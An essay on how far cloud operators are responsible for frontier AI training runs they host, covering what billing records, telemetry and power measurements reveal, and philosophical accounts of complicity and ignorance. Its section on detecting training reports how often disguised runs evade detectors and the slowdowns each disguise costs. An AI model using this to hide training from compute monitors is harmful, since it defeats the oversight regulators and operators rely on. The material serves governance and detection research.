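# Cloud operators and AI training runs: what they can see, what they can stop, and how responsible that makes them

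## What a cloud operator does in a training run, and the claim about its responsibility

A cloud operator runs data centres and rents their computing power to customers, including AI developers, the firms that design and train AI models. Most developers at the frontier do not own the chips they train on. *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic also rents from Microsoft and SpaceX. If a model trained on rented machines turned out to be dangerous, the cloud operator would have helped to make it. How much moral responsibility the operator would bear depends first on what hosting the training involves.

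A training run is the continuous computation, lasting weeks or months, in which a developer builds a model from data. The model is essentially a very long list of numbers. The developer's program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error, and repeats the process with the next batch. A single chip would take too long, so the program divides the work among thousands of accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs and TPUs built for the arithmetic that AI models need.

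The accelerators have to exchange results throughout the run, so developers want them close together on a fast network. The fullest study of the operator's position, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), calls a single computer in a data centre a node and a group of linked nodes a cluster. Engineers have become better at spreading a run over scattered hardware, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that frontier developers still prefer large clusters.

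The size of a training run is measured in operations (single additions or multiplications). It equals the number of accelerators, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed they actually reach, times the length of the run in seconds. A US executive order, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of that speed would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

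The developer writes the code, chooses the data and starts the run. The operator supplies the building, power, cooling, machines and network, repairs what breaks, and grants or revokes access. Heim and colleagues describe a similar split in security: the operator guards the premises, keeps the hardware's built-in software up to date and isolates customers from one another, while each customer protects its own data and decides which of its staff may log in. An operator can do all its work without reading the customer's code. That work continues throughout the run, whereas a chip maker's contribution mostly ends at delivery. When a component fails, the developer can resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, but it needs working machines from the operator to do so.

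That chip maker belongs to a longer supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuit patterns, and TSMC in Taiwan uses them to fabricate chips. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design the chips, and other firms make the memory that goes with them. Cloud operators install the finished hardware, and developers rent it. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) describes the steps before the cloud as the most concentrated, with each dominated by a handful of firms and often by just one. The cloud market is concentrated too, though less so. One company can hold several positions in this chain. Google, for example, designs TPUs, rents them out and trains its own models on them.

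### Four ways to rent

"Cloud operator" covers several different relationships with the customer. In the shared cloud, a customer rents machines from a pool that serves many others. PYMNTS's *AI Demand Is Fueling the Rise of Neoclouds* describes smaller firms leasing capacity by the hour or month for short training runs. A frontier developer could hardly work this way, since it needs tens of thousands of linked accelerators running together for weeks.

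For work on that scale, an operator can reserve a dedicated cluster, a large group of linked accelerators, for one customer in a data centre that may also house other customers. The operator still owns the machines and controls access to them. It has also negotiated the contract, so it knows which firm the customer is and how much hardware that firm wanted.

Sometimes one customer takes a whole data centre. Amazon's cloud division is building a campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood lists at 2.2 gigawatts and 30 data centres. Epoch AI put the computing equipment there at 1,037 megawatts by the end of November 2026. SpaceX has leased all of its Colossus 1 site to Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026). In Abilene, Texas, the operator, Oracle, is itself a tenant. Crusoe is building and co-owns the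 campus and leases it to Oracle, which runs the site and rents out the computing power, according to Sacra's *GPU Clouds Becoming AI Landlords*. The customer there is OpenAI. An operator that devotes a site to one AI developer cannot plausibly say it didn't know what kind of customer it had, but it may not know whether the machines are training a new model on a given day or running an existing one for users.

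The fourth arrangement is the bare building, where the landlord provides only a structure with enough power and cooling. Creative Strategies' *The Hyperscaler Capacity Partner Hierarchy* contrasts this with a managed service because the tenant can own the accelerators, decide how to network them and keep the work under its own control software.

Anthropic is moving part of the way in this direction with a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. It leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated facilities that others run for it, the first of which opened in 2026 (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026, citing the company's prospectus). Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes who owns and leases what at Lake Mariner, one of five sites in the buildout. Companies set up by the developer TeraWulf own the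 buildings. Fluidstack rents them and supplies Anthropic with the space and operating services. A separate company owns the racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Google backs part of the rent, and the chip maker Broadcom backs most of the equipment debt.

It is not obvious which of these firms is "the operator". Fluidstack comes closest, but it owns neither the building nor the chips. The landlord might be able to cut the power without being able to see the work. The companies on the site may therefore differ in what they know about a run and whether they can stop it. If customers move from rented clusters to bare buildings, the cloud industry could lose both knowledge of runs and control over them.

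Some developers have no outside operator. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and SpaceXAI typically receive computing power from their parent companies. Heim and colleagues warn that a developer and an operator within the same company have an incentive to collude, so the operator no longer provides an independent check. The parent company is responsible for such a run as its own project.

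### The claim in six premises

Heim and colleagues argue that operators should have "legal obligations and ethical responsibilities" in AI development, because they can keep records, verify what customers do and cut off those who break rules. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, want a system that prevents dangerous training runs by denying them computing power. Both are proposals about what operators could do for regulation. It takes a further argument to conclude that, of all the firms that supply a developer with computing, the operator is the most responsible for what comes out. The argument can run as follows:

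1. The cloud operator knows of the training run.
2. The operator can stop the run.
3. Upstream firms, meaning the makers of chips, memory and chip-making machines, can do neither.
4. Knowledge of a harm and the power to prevent it increase a firm's responsibility for that harm.
5. Being replaceable reduces a firm's responsibility.
6. In the operator's case the increase outweighs the reduction.

The ranking covers only suppliers. The developer is still mainly responsible for any wrong, and the operator's share of the responsibility is complicity, which means responsibility for contributing to someone else's wrong.

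Contracts, invoices and technical measurements are relevant to premise 1, which says that the operator knows a run is taking place. An operator has a great advantage over outsiders because it knows which customer it is billing. Epoch AI, which studies data centres from satellite images, warns that the images may not show who owns the chips or who uses them. Anthropic told investors, in the prospectus that Forlini read, that its cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its computing needs. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that one operator's records do not cover a customer's work with other operators or at the customer's own sites. The argument also has a gap, because premise 4 is about knowing of a harm, not just knowing of a run. An operator could know the customer, the start date and the size of the cluster without knowing whether the model will be dangerous.

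The evidence for premise 2 comes partly from engineering and partly from law. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off a customer's account as highly feasible, and operators already do it. Acting against one particular model is harder, because the operator would have to look at the customer's code or data to find it. Contracts and past suspensions show whether an operator may cut off a customer, and with what consequences.

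Premise 3 seems to hold for a run already in progress. In 2024, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield discussed hardware controls including chips that could connect at high speed to only a few others, which did not yet exist, and a digital "start switch" shared among several parties, which they called more speculative. An upstream firm can still refuse the next order, which would affect later runs. A contract can also give it rights over hardware after delivery. If Anthropic defaults on the lease for its TPU racks, Broadcom may take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, according to Epoch AI's account of the financing. That right exists to protect lenders, but a chip supplier could bargain for a similar clause for safety.

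Premise 4 is a moral principle, so it can be tested against cases and against how the law treats people who help others do wrong, but measurement can't settle it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives it some support, arguing that placing the full regulatory burden on one party in an AI supply chain makes that party liable for things outside its knowledge and control. If that is the objection to liability, more knowledge and control should justify more liability. But the paper's point is that responsibility is spread along the chain, which fits poorly with trying to identify the single most responsible supplier.

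Premise 5 depends partly on a factual question, whether a developer that loses one operator can find another. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so a developer that loses a large operator has few others of that size to turn to. But Epoch AI also finds that much of the world's AI computing power is not used by the top developers, and Anthropic has built software that distributes its work over four families of chips and several clouds. Timing probably matters more than any of this. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic procures computing power 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, which suggests that an operator is much easier to replace over two years than over two weeks. The premise also assumes that someone is less responsible if somebody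 else would have done the same, which is a moral claim that needs its own argument.

The remaining premise, 6, is the hardest to support because there is no common unit for weighing "more responsible because it knew" against "less responsible because others would have stepped in". Philosophers usually make such comparisons with pairs of cases that differ in only one respect, to see whether the judgement changes. The premise could also hold when the operator supplies a dedicated cluster but fail when it supplies only a bare building.

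### What "responsible" can mean

People use "responsible" in at least three senses. A firm is causally responsible if it contributed to the outcome, so every company in the chain is, including the power utility. A firm is responsible in the sense of being to blame if it knew or should have known what it was contributing to, had a fair chance to do otherwise, and went ahead. And a firm can be responsible for acting now, whatever it did before. Someone who comes across a drowning child did not cause the danger and so far deserves no blame, but ought to help.

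A regulator can penalise a company even when its causal part was routine. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) records that the US Federal Communications Commission fined the carrier Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting AI-generated calls that imitated President Biden's voice. Lingo's part was routine because it carried the calls as carriers do.

Being physically close to a harm does not by itself make someone blameworthy. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) discusses what philosophers call the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to a harm, its most immediate causes often lie somewhere other than where the decisions were made. A training run fits this description well, because it runs on hardware in the operator's data centre while the developer makes the decisions elsewhere. Asking the participants who is responsible doesn't help much. Widder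 and Nafus's 2023 interviews, which *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises, found that engineers accept responsibility only for the components under their direct control, but they may be responsible for more than that.

An operator's power to stop a run matters most for whether it has a duty to act now, while blame depends more on what it knew when it signed the contract and in the months afterwards. If another operator would restart the run within a week, stopping it may prevent very little, which weakens any duty based on prevention. This leaves open whether the first operator does wrong by taking part.

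The wrong in question is that a developer exposes people to some chance of catastrophe without their consent. Most of that danger lies in what the finished model could do, or help someone do, and the training run matters because the model cannot exist without it. Imposing the risk is wrong even if no disaster follows, just as it is wrong to speed through a red light even if you hit nobody.

The size of the risk is disputed. Al Ramiah and colleagues say the danger of catastrophic harm from large training runs is growing. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, does not believe that agents built on language models can, on their own, become superintelligent and threaten human existence. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that the reasoning behind such fears treats a speculative future technology as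 a given and uses precise-looking numbers to disguise ignorance.

The case against operators therefore depends on how serious the risk from frontier training is. If the risk is negligible, neither they nor anyone else in the chain has a catastrophe to answer for. If it is serious, the duty to act now is the sense of "responsible" that matters most in practice, because blaming an operator after a catastrophe would come too late to be of much use. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield accept that penalties after the event suit many of the harms AI may cause, but they make an exception for harms so large that nobody could compensate the victims.

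## What a cloud operator can see of a customer's training run

When a well-known AI developer leases a whole site, the operator knows from the contract who the customer is and has nothing to detect. Measurement matters when the customer is little-known, when many tenants share a site, or when a well-known developer may switch its machines between training a model and answering users' questions from one week to the next.

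For a 2024 study, Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small cloud firms, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave, and interviewed six commercial operators between October 2023 and February 2024. They then sorted what an operator might know into five layers, from the name on the account down to the customer's code. The study describes practice in early 2024, and some of its assumptions about frontier training are now dated, but the layers still provide a workable order for asking what an operator knows.

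### Five layers of information

Cloud operators already collect customers' names, billing addresses and card details, as well as the internet addresses from which they log in and when. They may also hold tax numbers and copies of identity documents. These records identify who is paying, or at least who claims to be. Of the information an operator can see, this is the easiest to falsify, and Heim and colleagues think customers could fake much of it. Banks have the same problem with risky clients and respond with "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning a report on who really owns a company. No operator could do that for every account, but only a few customers ask for a cluster large enough for frontier training, and for those the cost would be tiny compared with the value of the contract.

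Billing records are much firmer evidence. They list which machines a customer rented, how many, and for how many hours. Operators need this information to get paid, and because they write the records themselves, Heim and colleagues judge that a customer would find them very hard or impossible to alter. An operator can tell from the records what training the customer could have done. In 2024, a request for tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network was already a likely sign of large-scale training, and the length of the rental shows whether a run of a given size was possible. But the records don't show what the machines did, and a customer that reserves a machine normally pays the same whether it is busy or idle.

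The third layer is data about the cluster as a whole, such as its power consumption and the traffic between its nodes. Operators already collect this data to keep the service running properly. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to be recognisable from it because the accelerators would work at a fairly constant rate, the nodes would exchange results in regular ways, and there would be little communication with the internet. A customer can change its program to alter these measurements, though this would probably slow the run.

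Data about individual nodes is more detailed, and includes how busy each accelerator's cores are and how fast data moves through its memory. Some operators collected it in 2024, and the others could have done so with existing tools. It helps an operator distinguish kinds of work and count operations more accurately. Customers can distort this data too, though doing so would probably slow their work. Privacy starts to become a problem at this level, because some detailed measurements could expose something about the customer's data.

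The innermost layer is the customer's code, data and run settings. Anyone who could see these could answer most questions about a model in training. Operators do not collect them, so they hold no record of this layer that a customer could falsify. Operators design their services so that staff cannot ordinarily inspect it, and their terms allow access only with the customer's permission, to keep the cluster working, or when the law compels it.

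The number of these layers an operator has depends on what it rents out. Heim and colleagues had in mind a firm that owns and runs the machines. A landlord who rents out only the building has just the tenant's name, the lease and the electricity meter readings.

### Counting operations

An operator's most reliable records therefore concern quantity. Heim and colleagues use the term compute accounting for estimating how many operations a customer has used. In its simplest form it applies the formula for the size of a training run to everything the customer has rented:

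operations = accelerators × peak speed × utilisation × time

Take 100,000 accelerators with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed (their utilisation) for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10^26

That is three times the reporting threshold in the former US executive order. The order also required firms to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, if its network was fast enough. The cluster in this example is capable of exactly 10^20 operations a second.

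The operator knows three of the four numbers from its own records but has to assume or measure the fourth, utilisation. Heim and colleagues call an estimate "theoretical" if it uses an assumed figure and "empirical" if it uses a measured one. To measure utilisation, an operator can read the chips' instruction counters, track data moving to and from memory, or use power draw as a proxy. Power is the crudest of these measures because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done, so each type of chip needs its own calibration. An error in the utilisation figure may not matter much. If the true utilisation in the example were 20%, the total would still be about 1.6 × 10^26.

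A bigger problem is that the total covers everything the customer did on those machines. The customer may have used it all for one long run, a dozen smaller ones, experiments it later abandoned, or running finished models for users. Even a measured total is therefore only an upper bound on the operations that any single run performed on the operator's machines.

For a large developer this bound is very loose. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. As an illustration, if all of it went on H100s at $3 an hour each, running at 40% utilisation, it would buy about 5 × 10^27 operations in those three months, or 50 times the old reporting threshold.

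Yet most individual models took far less than that. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that some of these had advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) adds that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter there points out that the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

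An operator can split a customer's total into its parts only by taking further measurements or by relying on a breakdown from the customer. Some developers may be willing to provide one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computing power as one of three things the company wants the public to be able to track.

Kaplan's disclosure also weakens the case for judging a model's ability by the size of its training run. Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that new capabilities and their risks would probably appear first in models trained with a great deal of computing. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, now says that computing tracks the frontier less closely than outsiders expected, because much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. He concludes that a threshold of 10^26 can miss capable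 models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 instead. McCandlish still considers computing power an important foundation of AI research, and more of it normally helps for a given algorithm, but two developers with different algorithms can produce similar models with very different amounts of computing.

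This gives an operator reason to look at smaller clusters that run for longer. The cluster in the example would pass 10^25 operations in less than three days. A cluster a tenth of the size would need 29 days, and presumably far more customers can rent 10,000 accelerators for a month than can rent 100,000. backslashN concludes, more pessimistically, that plans to monitor only the largest clusters may fail because smaller, unmonitored ones could soon be enough to train a dangerous model, if they aren't already.

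Developers have measures that are more informative about a model than its operation count, such as loss, a score for how well the model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own curve. Kaplan considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after that first stage, but notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model learns, among other things, to write code and solve scientific problems. The customer's program calculates the loss and operators do not collect it, so an operator would learn it only if the developer published it.

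### Telling training from other work

AI developers use accelerators mainly for training and for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Workload classification means using billing records and telemetry (routine measurements of the hardware, such as power draw) to try to tell such uses apart. In 2024 Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that reached 95% accuracy on a public data set of more than 3,000 accelerator jobs from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They gave that figure little weight because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, and because even a 5% error rate might be too high for an operator that has to report its findings to a regulator.

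Four experiments in 2026 went further, all exploiting the fact that training and inference use the hardware differently. Inference only passes data forward through the model, while training must also work out how to adjust the model's numbers, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes about three times as much energy as processing it once.

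*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips routinely supply, including power draw, temperature and memory in use, each taken once a second. The readings do not give access to the model or its data, and collecting them does not slow the customer's work. The experiment covered 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop card to the data-centre B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

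The researchers then fitted a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among several hundred decision trees, and tested it on runs it had not seen. Over 30-second windows it was right 98.2% of the time, catching 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of everything else. When the researchers left one model of chip out of the examples it learned from and then tested it on that chip, its accuracy on undisguised work was above 99% in every case. This is useful to operators because they replace their hardware every few years.

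The main limit is scale, since no machine in the experiment had more than eight accelerators. The whole data set amounts to about 117 accelerator-hours, which a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would use in about four seconds. The method also relies on trustworthy readings. An ordinary cloud tenant controls its own software but not the underlying system from which the operator takes the readings. When the tenant runs the whole machine, the operator can't trust the readings as much.

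A reading taken outside the chip avoids that difficulty. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and sampled it ten million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 publicly downloadable language models and 25 non-AI jobs. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on language models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training is a brief, distinctive change in power draw when the program updates the model's weights.

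All of these measurements come from one chip, so it is unclear whether the classifier would work on another H200, let alone another type of chip. The largest model measured had 21 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model). The experiment also assumed an outside inspector who does not trust whoever controls the hardware. A cloud operator that owns the machines is in an easier position, and would probably use the readings it already has before attaching probes to thousands of cables.

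Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also worked with one H200, but tested whether the chip was doing the work its user had declared. He fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work (idling and two phases of inference) so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. Across 23.4 hours of recordings, it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained hidden training. In a day of test recordings, it caught all 188 hidden episodes that counted towards the result, with a median delay of three seconds.

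The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. The detector raised none during the 28 minutes of real inference, though a test that short can't rule out as many as six an hour. The model was also very small, with 168 million parameters. An alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared, and work unrelated to AI set the detector off almost continuously.

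Kimpson's approach would suit a customer that has agreed to use a cluster only for inference, but it would help little with a developer whose contract lets it run any workload. Even with an inference-only customer, the operator would have to record the permitted work carefully to build a reference for the monitor. When Kimpson built a reference from a few minutes of a single day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. A flawed reference can also cause the monitor to miss training.

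Only one of the four experiments covered a whole data centre, and it was a simulation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) modelled the total power draw of a site where one large job takes 90% of the power. In a big training run, thousands of accelerators calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power draw should rise and fall with them. The researchers tracked this rhythm, which drifts as hardware slows down or heats up, using a technique from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. The technique detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of power data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

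This could matter a good deal to the landlord of a bare building, who has little to go on besides an electricity meter. Detection worked when the meter took at least two readings a second, but with one reading a second it fell to about a third of runs. The simulated training follows published measurements, but the researchers had to devise the inference side themselves and have not checked it against a real site. They also warn that the method detects a rhythm that other work can share. Processing a large batch of requests in step, for example, might look much the same.

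The measured results come from runs on one to eight accelerators, and the data-centre result comes from a model of a data centre. Larger runs may be easier to recognise. Rahman and Tajdari found training on several chips harder to hide than training on one, because the chips have to communicate. But a real site may host many jobs at once, and none of these experiments included a frontier run.

They also did not concentrate on reinforcement learning, which has become very important since 2024. Their ordinary training runs mostly trained a model on a fixed collection of examples or fine-tuned it on a smaller one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the program then adjusts it according to how good they were. Much of such a run consists of generating text, so from outside it may look a lot like inference. A detector tuned to the first stage of training could therefore miss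 the stage in which a model learns some of its most consequential skills.

Customers may also disguise a run, and the rate of detection then depends heavily on whether the detector has met that disguise before.

| Experiment | Source of the signal | Disguised training detected |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | On-chip readings, up to eight chips, measured | 95.2% on average for disguises new to the detector; 43–87% where the customer had studied an earlier version of it |
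| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cable of one chip, measured | At least 99% for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Supply current of one chip, measured | At least 99.9% of windows |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole site, simulated | For the strongest disguise, 27% of five-minute windows, but 87% of runs within a day |

A customer has to keep a disguise working for weeks, which gives the operator more time to detect it. Throughout that period, the disguise slows training or requires more computing. Gargiulo and Kulp measured losses of between 28% and 69% of training speed. In the simulated data centre, the most successful disguise did not reduce speed, but a small test model needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. The customer has to rent that extra computing, and if it rents from the same operator, the extra use appears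 on its bill.

### False alarms when most customers are innocent

The false-positive rate here is the share of non-training cases that a test flags as training. Training is lawful and ordinary, and an operator would want to detect it only because a rule or a contract applies to runs above a certain size.

A classifier with a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms when training runs are rare. Suppose an operator has 1,000 customers, ten of whom are training large models. If it used Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, with the error rates from their experiment, it would catch nearly all of the ten but also flag 3.06% of the other 990, or about 30 customers. Three out of four alarms would be wrong, even though the classifier is 98% accurate. In the experiment, about 97% of the alarms were right, but more than 60% of the runs were training.

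This calculation assumes each customer is tested once, but a monitor would run all the time. There are 120 half-minute windows in an hour, so if the errors fell at random, a rate of 3.06% would mean nearly four false flags an hour on every machine. In practice, a few unusual but innocent kinds of work would probably set off the alarm repeatedly, while most customers would never set it off. That would be unpleasant for the customers affected but easier to fix, because the operator could investigate once and add the case to the classifier's examples.

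Operators have other ways to reduce false alarms. Kimpson's monitor reacts only when it has flagged three out of five consecutive windows. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability, so its user can choose the threshold for acting. They expect a cloud operator to choose a higher threshold than a regulator looking for covert training would, and so to miss more runs. The simulated data-centre method accumulates evidence over a day and has a target false-alarm rate of 0.1% for each run it monitors. At that rate, the 990 innocent customers would produce about one false alarm a day in total.

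The most effective way to reduce false alarms is to filter customers by their billing records. Suppose the records show that only 20 of the 1,000 customers have rented enough accelerators for a large run, and that the ten who are training are among them. Only ten innocent customers remain, and the same classifier would flag 0.3 of them on average, so nearly every alarm would be correct. Heim and colleagues recommend this kind of filter, and it suits the market for frontier computing, which has a small number of large customers.

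If better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a capable model from 10^26 operations to 10^25, the operator has to lower the filter's threshold and let more customers through to the second stage. Most of the additional customers will be doing something other than training such models, which makes classification harder even if the classifier's error rates stay the same.

### What stays hidden

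An operator can know who the customer is, have a fair estimate of the number of operations, and be able to tell that the machines are training a model, but still not know what data the customer is using. The 2023 executive order had a special reporting rule for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but Heim and colleagues found that operators could not verify the type of data without looking at the customer's code or files. Without that access, operators also cannot verify the model's design, whether the developer ran a particular safety test, or how the model did on it.

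It is harder for an operator to tell what a run is for or how the resulting model will behave. Two runs of the same size on the same hardware could look almost identical from outside, yet produce models that respond quite differently when someone asks for help with a crime. In an extreme case from Kimpson's experiment, some training runs discarded every update, so the model never changed, and the detector flagged them exactly as it flagged the others. A power trace can thus indicate that a chip is performing training computations without establishing that they will produce a new model. An operator that sees a run may therefore still know nothing about how dangerous it is.

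In an ordinary cloud, the customer's code and data stay private partly because the operator has promised not to look. Heim and colleagues describe the internal controls behind that promise, such as audits of which employees gained access to customer data, when, and with whose authorisation. Confidential computing replaces much of this promise with hardware protections. The processor runs the customer's code inside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and the customer decides what leaves it and who may read it. By 2024, Nvidia's H100 and data-centre processors from Intel and AMD had this feature, and cloud firms were increasingly offering it.

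Under confidential computing, an operator that grew suspicious could not look inside the machine, even if it was willing to break its contract with the customer. A court order addressed to the operator might produce nothing readable, and the authorities would have to go to the developer. The operator would still have the account, the bill and the power draw. This is one reason why experiments with power cables and electricity meters may become more important as operators lose the ability to look inside the machines.

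A customer could also use the same hardware to prove one chosen fact, for instance that it had run a particular test or left a particular data set out of training, without revealing anything else. When Heim and colleagues wrote, several organisations were developing software for this, but no one had fully validated it in commercial use, and the methods for training runs were less developed than those for finished models. The customer must also cooperate, since it decides what the protected area discloses. An operator that wants such proofs would do best to ask for them before signing the contract, while it can still refuse to provide the cluster.

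## From seeing a run to knowing that it is dangerous

An operator that hosts a very large training run knows from its own billing records that it is supplying the machines, but it may know little else. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), distinguish between knowing that you are contributing to something and knowing that the thing is wrong. For example, a man who drives three others across town may know that he is giving them a lift but not that they have just robbed a bank.

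An operator can know that it is contributing to a training run, and roughly what the run is for, without knowing how dangerous the result will be. Suppose a customer has rented 100,000 accelerators for three months and the power readings look like training. The operator knows that the run is using its machines, and if the customer sells chatbots, the run is probably building a language model. But the operator can't tell from its measurements how dangerous that model will be.

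The developer may not know that a run is dangerous either. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company determined only on 7 August 2026 that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety rules. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, describes that level as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI was already running the model by then, and its cloud host could hardly have known of the danger sooner.

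If the wrong is exposing people to a risk, though, an operator needs to know only that the run is risky and that the developer's precautions are too weak, not that the model will turn out badly. An outsider could learn a good deal about those precautions while the model's abilities are still unknown, much as a bus company can check a coach's brakes without predicting a crash.

### Ignorance that excuses and ignorance that does not

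Some operators will know of a danger, perhaps because an engineer at the developer told them. Others will not know but should have, meaning that a reasonable firm in their position would have found out. The philosopher Holly Smith, in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), discusses a doctor who harms a baby with a treatment he would have known to be dangerous if he had kept up with his medical journals. When he treats the baby, he is doing what he believes is best. If he is to blame, the fault seems to lie in his earlier failure to read the journals.

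An operator's chance to find out whether a run is dangerous usually comes when it negotiates the contract and can ask for a description of the developer's safety tests or a promise to report accidents. An operator that asked for nothing then cannot later excuse itself by saying that nobody told it. Gideon Rosen's *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) sets a stricter condition for blame: ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from an earlier failure that the person knew was wrong. Many careless people never knowingly failed in this way. On Rosen's view, an operator that never thought about the danger might escape blame, which seems too generous to a firm with a legal department and a contract worth billions.

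Deliberate ignorance is worse than carelessness, and American law often treats it as equal to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court said that deliberate ignorance, or wilful blindness, requires a person to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The manufacturer in the case had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy. The Court held that a jury could find this to be wilful blindness.

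An operator that promises not to read its customers' files also ensures that it won't learn certain things. But it makes the same promise to hospitals and banks, for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI, and the promise would be worth little if the operator could break it whenever it became curious. The same is true of confidential computing. Either arrangement would look more like the fryer case if an operator offered it to a particular developer because its managers suspected something and did not want it confirmed.

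Neither arrangement stops an operator from asking questions. Privacy is a good excuse for not inspecting the code, but a poor one for not asking who can halt the run, how quickly, and when someone last tested the mechanism.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

One case shows how an operator can learn what a customer is doing, though it involved stored phone calls, not AI training. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022. The unit used a separate area of Azure with extra security. Leaked files indicated that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, which the Guardian equated to about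 200 million hours of audio. Intelligence sources told the paper that the recordings had helped officers prepare air strikes.

Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military once. After protests by employees and earlier press reports, it interviewed dozens of staff, examined documents and hired an outside firm. On 15 May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI products to target or harm people in Gaza. But it said it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry did on clouds that other companies supplied. When the Guardian's August story appeared, Microsoft replied that it had not been aware of any surveillance of civilians or collection of their calls through its services.

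On 15 August Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, and noted that its terms of service prohibit storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the reviewers had not opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. They had worked from the company's own business records: financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records supported parts of the Guardian's story, including that the ministry used AI services and storage in the Netherlands.

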